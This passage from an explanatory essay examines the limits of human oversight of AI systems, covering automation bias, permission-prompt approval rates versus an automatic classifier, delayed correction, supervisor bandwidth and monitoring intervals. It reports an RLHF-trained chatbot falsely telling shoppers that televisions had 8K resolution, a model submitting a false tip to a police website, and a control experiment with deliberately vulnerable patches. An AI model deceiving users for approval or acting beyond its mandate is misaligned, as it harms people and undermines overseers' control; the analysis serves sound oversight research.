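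Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If the operator's only job is to watch, an automatic alarm therefore has to take over the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

She also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. Similarly, in software, a newcomer who has always used agents may miss a wrong command that a developer who has repaired databases by hand might spot at once. But experienced developers can also trust agents too readily. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which such developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

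### Developers and permission prompts

Much like the people in the flight simulations, a developer who approves a coding agent's commands has other work to do and oversees a system that is nearly always right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97% and announced that a classifier, a model that judges whether a command is dangerous, would replace most of these prompts by default.

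To compare the two, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

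| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Human detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates come from different people and don't show how any one person's attention changed over time. If testers who approved prompts quickly were also more likely to reach the fiftieth, that could explain part of the decline.

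The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about damage and knew less about what was normal. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rates for the study, so we cannot tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or had set a high threshold. In an earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

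Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports a change that makes the product more convenient. An independent team should repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact figures. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a long series of routine prompts gives little protection.

There is also some evidence from real use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users choose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

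The company also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate does not prove that users detect errors better in plans, though they may well read plans more carefully. Plans may contain more to object to, and users can reject a sound plan because they changed their minds. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant errors in plans too and count how many users caught them.

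Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if requests for review are rare enough to stand out, but the study did not test whether people examine rare requests more carefully.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Permission prompts mostly test whether people notice a problem, while medical advice from a language model also tests whether they keep a correct judgement when the model contradicts it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model cited a source that supported its answer, physicians adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time, up from 34%) but resisted incorrect advice less often (35% of the time, down from 92%).

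The physicians themselves rated whether each source supported the answer. Those already inclined to believe an answer may have more readily rated its source as supportive, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. Still, citations were associated with less resistance to wrong answers, even though they are supposed to help readers check them.

Explaining an AI's recommendations may not prevent automation bias. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

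### Remedies

The most obvious remedies did little in the laboratory. Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not reduce omission or commission errors. The second crew members also had multiplication problems to solve, so a colleague with no other task might have helped more. Putting the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions did not reduce either kind of error, and telling students that they must check the aid had no significant effect. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not affect omission errors.

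Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes to the work itself, including having overseers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't serve as their starting point. The record also lets an auditor see later who changed their mind. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Doctors can therefore go first and still benefit, but the trial doesn't show that going first prevents errors. The study of 46 physicians gives a reason to doubt that it does, because many of them gave up correct answers they had already reached unaided.

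Anthropic's study shows that planted errors are a good way to measure attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or get more training. It is less clear whether planted errors keep people attentive. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In the 1992 experiment, people stayed alert when the failure rate changed, but not when it held steady at seven per block. If planted errors help, varying how often they appear may matter more than planting many. The practice also amounts to workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance.

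In batch review, the agent finishes a coherent piece of work and shows all the changes together. The developer can then see how a deleted file relates to the rest of the task, which may not be clear from a single prompt. The higher rejection rate for plans is consistent with people engaging more with larger units, but this evidence is indirect. Because batch review happens after the agent has acted, it suits changes the developer can undo.

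Rotation could mean moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had eighteen people do a task manually, give it to the computer and then take it back, in ten-minute turns, while six others had no automation. Automating the task helped with some of the others, and returning to manual control caused no lasting loss of performance. Short turns therefore seem safe, but the experiment did not test whether they restore attention or preserve skill over months. Shorter sessions would plausibly help, given the decline after 20 minutes in the 1993 experiments.

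### Whether people will adapt

One objection to redesigning oversight in these ways is that the effects are real but modest, and that designers would be solving a temporary problem, because people will get used to AI agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent expects the user to authorise actions during a multi-step plan. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time, and cite users' reports of flagging attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

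The essay study is weak evidence because reduced brain connectivity during writing does not show that someone has become worse at catching an agent's errors. The older research is more relevant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. However, participants in the classic experiments practiced for hours, and people may learn more over years of use.

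Some users have already adapted by writing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version had such rules by June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These rules can save attention for commands that need it, but many were broad enough to let almost any command through.

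## Limits from delay, overseer bandwidth and machine speed

An alert overseer who recognises every error can still fail to control an AI system. The correction may take effect too late, or the system may produce more work than one person can review.

### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to refuse a certain share of borderline requests. Let x be the gap between the actual share and that target. Staff correct the gap at a rate K per day, but their figures are τ days old. The simplest equation for this is

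dx/dt = −K · x(t − τ)

Without a delay, any positive K closes the gap. With a delay, staff keep pushing after the gap has closed, because their figures still show the old one, and the refusal rate overshoots. As Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, sets out, the gap dies away only if

K · τ < π/2 (about 1.57)

At this boundary, the swing neither grows nor shrinks, so it can be written as x = cos(ωt). This satisfies the equation only if ω = K and the delay is a quarter of the swing's period, so that ωτ = π/2. Substituting K for ω gives K · τ = π/2.

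With a seven-day delay, K must therefore stay below about 0.22 per day. At 0.1 the refusal rate overshoots a little and then settles, while at 0.3 each overshoot is larger than the last. The equation is an illustration, not a measured model of any AI system.

Real swings can't grow forever, since a chatbot can refuse at most every request. In Itkin's fuller model, an institution punishes unwanted behaviour based on old figures, and the swings level off at a certain size. The more abruptly the institution responds, the less delay it takes to start the swings. Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network. Agents that reacted immediately to the level of enforcement were stable without delay, but 96% of their runs developed large swings once the delay reached eight steps. Agents with a fixed policy never developed them, while agents that learned from past punishment did in 66% of runs at a delay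 of 20 steps, though many of their runs were unsteady even without delay. The agents are very simple, but the comparison suggests that delay matters most where users or AI agents adapt quickly to whatever a safety filter currently lets through.

The same instability occurs in hardware. With force feedback, an operator's hand feels the forces on a remote arm. Ferrell found in 1966 that delay makes this feedback unstable when combined with high loop gain, meaning a strong reaction to each error. An overseer can react more gently, or wait for each result before correcting again, as operators of delayed arms did, but either approach lets the original error last longer.

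### Judging before the consequences

In RLHF, raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so their feedback can be prompt but premature. A shopper may like a chatbot's advice and regret the purchase a week later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *RLHS* whether it would help to show raters the consequences before they judge.

In Liang and colleagues' main task, a chatbot advised a shopper on three products. The chatbot could see every feature, while the shopper had to ask. A larger language model played the shopper, chose a product or none, and compared the service from two chatbots. In ordinary RLHF, it made this comparison straight after choosing. In the hindsight version, a simulation first showed it whether the product met the shopper's requirements. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirements, and, for a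 suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the RLHF-trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, when neither did. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and those who bought an item could return it.

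| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row explains why a company that collects only immediate ratings could miss the problem, since the two chatbots look almost the same.

With simulation, the developer doesn't have to wait for real outcomes. The simulated outcome need not be accurate in every detail, but it must not depend on what the chatbot said, so that the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, but the consequences of medical or career advice unfold over years and depend on many other things. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such cases.

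### When delay matters less

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a more reassuring result. In their method, an AI agent considers several actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing. Other models score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of the default. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

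usefulness − λ × penalty

After each round, a controller adjusts λ, the weight on caution:

λ(next) = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss measures harm from 0 to 1, α is the average loss that people are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Harm makes the agent more cautious, and harmless rounds slowly relax it. If every loss comes to light within D rounds, the average loss over n rounds is at most

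α + (A + D + 1) / n

where A depends on the starting value of λ and the step size. Delay therefore adds only D/n. With D = 7, that is 7 percentage points after 100 rounds and 0.7 after 1,000.

This doesn't contradict the π/2 condition, because the bound applies to an average. The agent could swing between too much caution and too little while its average loss stays close to the target. The proof also requires a default that never causes harm, scores that always distinguish the default from other actions, and losses that become known. Overman and Bayati note that controlling an average is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

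The delay is also measured in rounds rather than days. If an agent makes 1,000 choices a day and its losses surface after a week, D = 7,000. The agent would need 700,000 rounds, or nearly two years, to bring the extra term down to one percentage point. A faster agent would take just as long, because D grows along with n.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Review takes time even when information is fresh. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, in a way that amounts to

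fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it.

Suppose a coding agent works for four minutes and then needs one minute of review. One developer can oversee five such agents (a fan-out of 4/1 + 1 = 5), since four can work while the developer reviews the fifth. If a manager assigns the developer eight agents, and each still needs a review every five minutes, eight reviews have to fit into 300 seconds, which leaves 37.5 seconds for each.

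The developer could insist on a full minute for each review and let the agents queue. A round then takes eight minutes and each agent works for four of them, so on average four agents are working at any moment, the same as with five agents. The three extra agents add no output unless the reviews get shorter, which gives an organisation that measures output a reason to tolerate hasty reviews.

Five is also optimistic. Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If the developer doesn't trust the agent enough and steps in after two minutes, when it could safely have run for four, fan-out drops to three.

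*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting times to the fan-out calculation for operators of unmanned aircraft. An aircraft waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, deals with other aircraft, or has yet to respond to a new situation (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009, in a presentation of the same title). If the developer needs 20 seconds to notice each request and recall the task, each turn takes 80 seconds and fan-out falls from five to four.

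The last kind of wait remains even in an on-the-loop system, where the operator handles only exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell found that this wait cut predicted capacity in such a system by 36% compared with a model that left out waiting. A similar cut would leave the developer with about three agents, though the figure for aircraft may not apply to software.

### How often to look

An overseer who doesn't wait for requests has to decide how often to check. In 1970, Sheridan analysed which interval gives the best overall value for a supervisor who resets the controls after each check. Frequent checks take more effort, while infrequent ones leave the controls set for conditions that have changed.

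A simpler case shows the trade-off. Suppose each check costs c minutes, errors start r times an hour, and each error adds h minutes of repair work for every hour it goes unnoticed. With a check every T hours, an error lasts T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

c/T + r × h × T/2

which is lowest at T = √(2c / (r × h)). If a check takes one minute, an error starts every ten hours and each hour of neglect adds 20 minutes of repairs, the developer should check once an hour. If errors become four times as frequent, the best interval halves.

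*Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) starts from the sampling theorem, under which a continuously varying reading needs two looks per cycle of its fastest variation. Moray describes an experiment by John Senders and colleagues in which people watched four dials that varied at different speeds. Beginners might look at each dial in turn, but after several hours of practice people's eye movements came close to the theorem's schedule without their noticing. People do less well in other tasks. *Supervisory sampling and control*, a study of people predicting a varying signal, found several consistent departures from the best strategy.

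Moray also points out that working out the interval and noticing when it has passed adds work for someone who can attend to only one source at a time. The people who watched the dials had hours to learn a stable pattern, but a developer whose agent gets a new model every few months may have to relearn how often it fails.

### How much a label can convey

Feedback for training has a bandwidth limit too. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the rater as a communication channel. What people want becomes a judgement in the rater's mind, and the judgement becomes a label. Each step can lose information. Suppose there are M equally likely things that people might want, only one response is right for each, and the label carries at most C bits about which one it is. In this simplest case, the bound is

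error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

If there are M = 1,024 possibilities, then log₂ M = 10. A rating on a 16-point scale carries at most four bits, so the error rate is at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 50%, however good the learning algorithm is.

Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower this limit. That follows in Cao's set-up because the learner receives only one label per target. But if two raters independently label the same target, their labels can carry up to eight bits in total, and the minimum error falls to 10%. With three labels, the formula no longer sets a minimum error. RLHF developers collect many comparisons partly because they expect the data to reveal preferences that hold across prompts, so the limit is weaker in practice than it is in Cao's set-up.

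Repeated labelling helps only if the raters' mistakes are at least partly independent. If the same persuasive argument misleads all of them, a thousand labels carry no more information about the target than one. Cao's bound is therefore most useful for explaining errors that raters share, such as those Wen and colleagues found when models learned to argue persuasively for wrong answers. In such cases, giving each rater more time or better tools may help more than adding raters.

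### Machines that act first

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people may act too slowly to control their machines. By the time a driver reacts, the car may already have hit the wall. Wiener worried that people's criticism of a fast machine might likewise come far too late to help.

The number of actions a machine takes after a fault begins is its rate of action multiplied by the delay before a stop takes effect. If a coding agent runs two commands a second, and the developer takes 30 seconds to notice a fault and 10 to stop the agent, it runs 80 more commands. A hundred agents with the same fault run 8,000 in that time.

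Even a single action can go undetected until it is too late to intervene if nobody is looking for it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam. Fortune reported in October, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A faster stop button would not have helped, because the delay was in finding out about the tip. Anthropic responded to this and similar incidents by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a limit that does not depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

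Moray observed that designers usually either let a process run slowly or put it under automatic control, perhaps because they sense that people can't keep up. For AI agents, automatic control means a fast inner loop in which software checks each action against limits that people have set, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted websites. Anthropic's command classifier, which stopped 89% of the planted dangerous commands, is one example.

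Delay does less harm when actions are reversible. If most of the 80 commands edited files that the developer can restore, the damage may be only a few minutes' work. Before emailing a customer, the system can wait for approval or allow a timed veto, though a ten-minute veto window works only if somebody checks within ten minutes.

Pausing an agent for review caps the number of unreviewed actions but wastes much of the machine's speed. If the agent runs two commands per second and stops after every 50 for a one-minute review, it works for 25 seconds and waits for 60, so it is idle about 70% of the time. People will be tempted to review faster or pause less often.

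Overman and Bayati's method is also an inner loop, and humans set its limit, the acceptable harm rate. They tested it on 300 real software problems. An agent wrote three patches for each problem, and the most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate vulnerability. Weaker models scored the patches.

| Choice of patch | Vulnerable patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
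| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Controller with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the minimal default | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The controller met its target, but the agent solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight. The controller also received feedback after each choice on whether the patch it had accepted was vulnerable. In practice, somebody would have to find that out, and a vulnerability can stay hidden for months.

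An automatic loop therefore needs oversight of its own. Early evidence of this came from McCandlish (1967), *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, in which operators could hand three delicate steps to automatic routines: picking up a block, finding the hole for it and setting it down. The routines did more to ease the strain of watching than to save time. Anecdotal evidence suggested that operators still wanted to see what a routine was doing so they could stay confident that it was working as they intended.

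A person can hardly watch every command when an AI issues two a second, or 7,200 an hour. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and a classifier stops 89% of those, about 0.8 dangerous commands an hour still get through. A person who reads a random 100 of the permitted commands each hour, and recognises every dangerous one among them, would find one about every 90 hours, by which time more than 70 would have run. Planting dangerous commands would give a quicker estimate of how often the classifier fails, provided they resemble the ones it would miss in practice.
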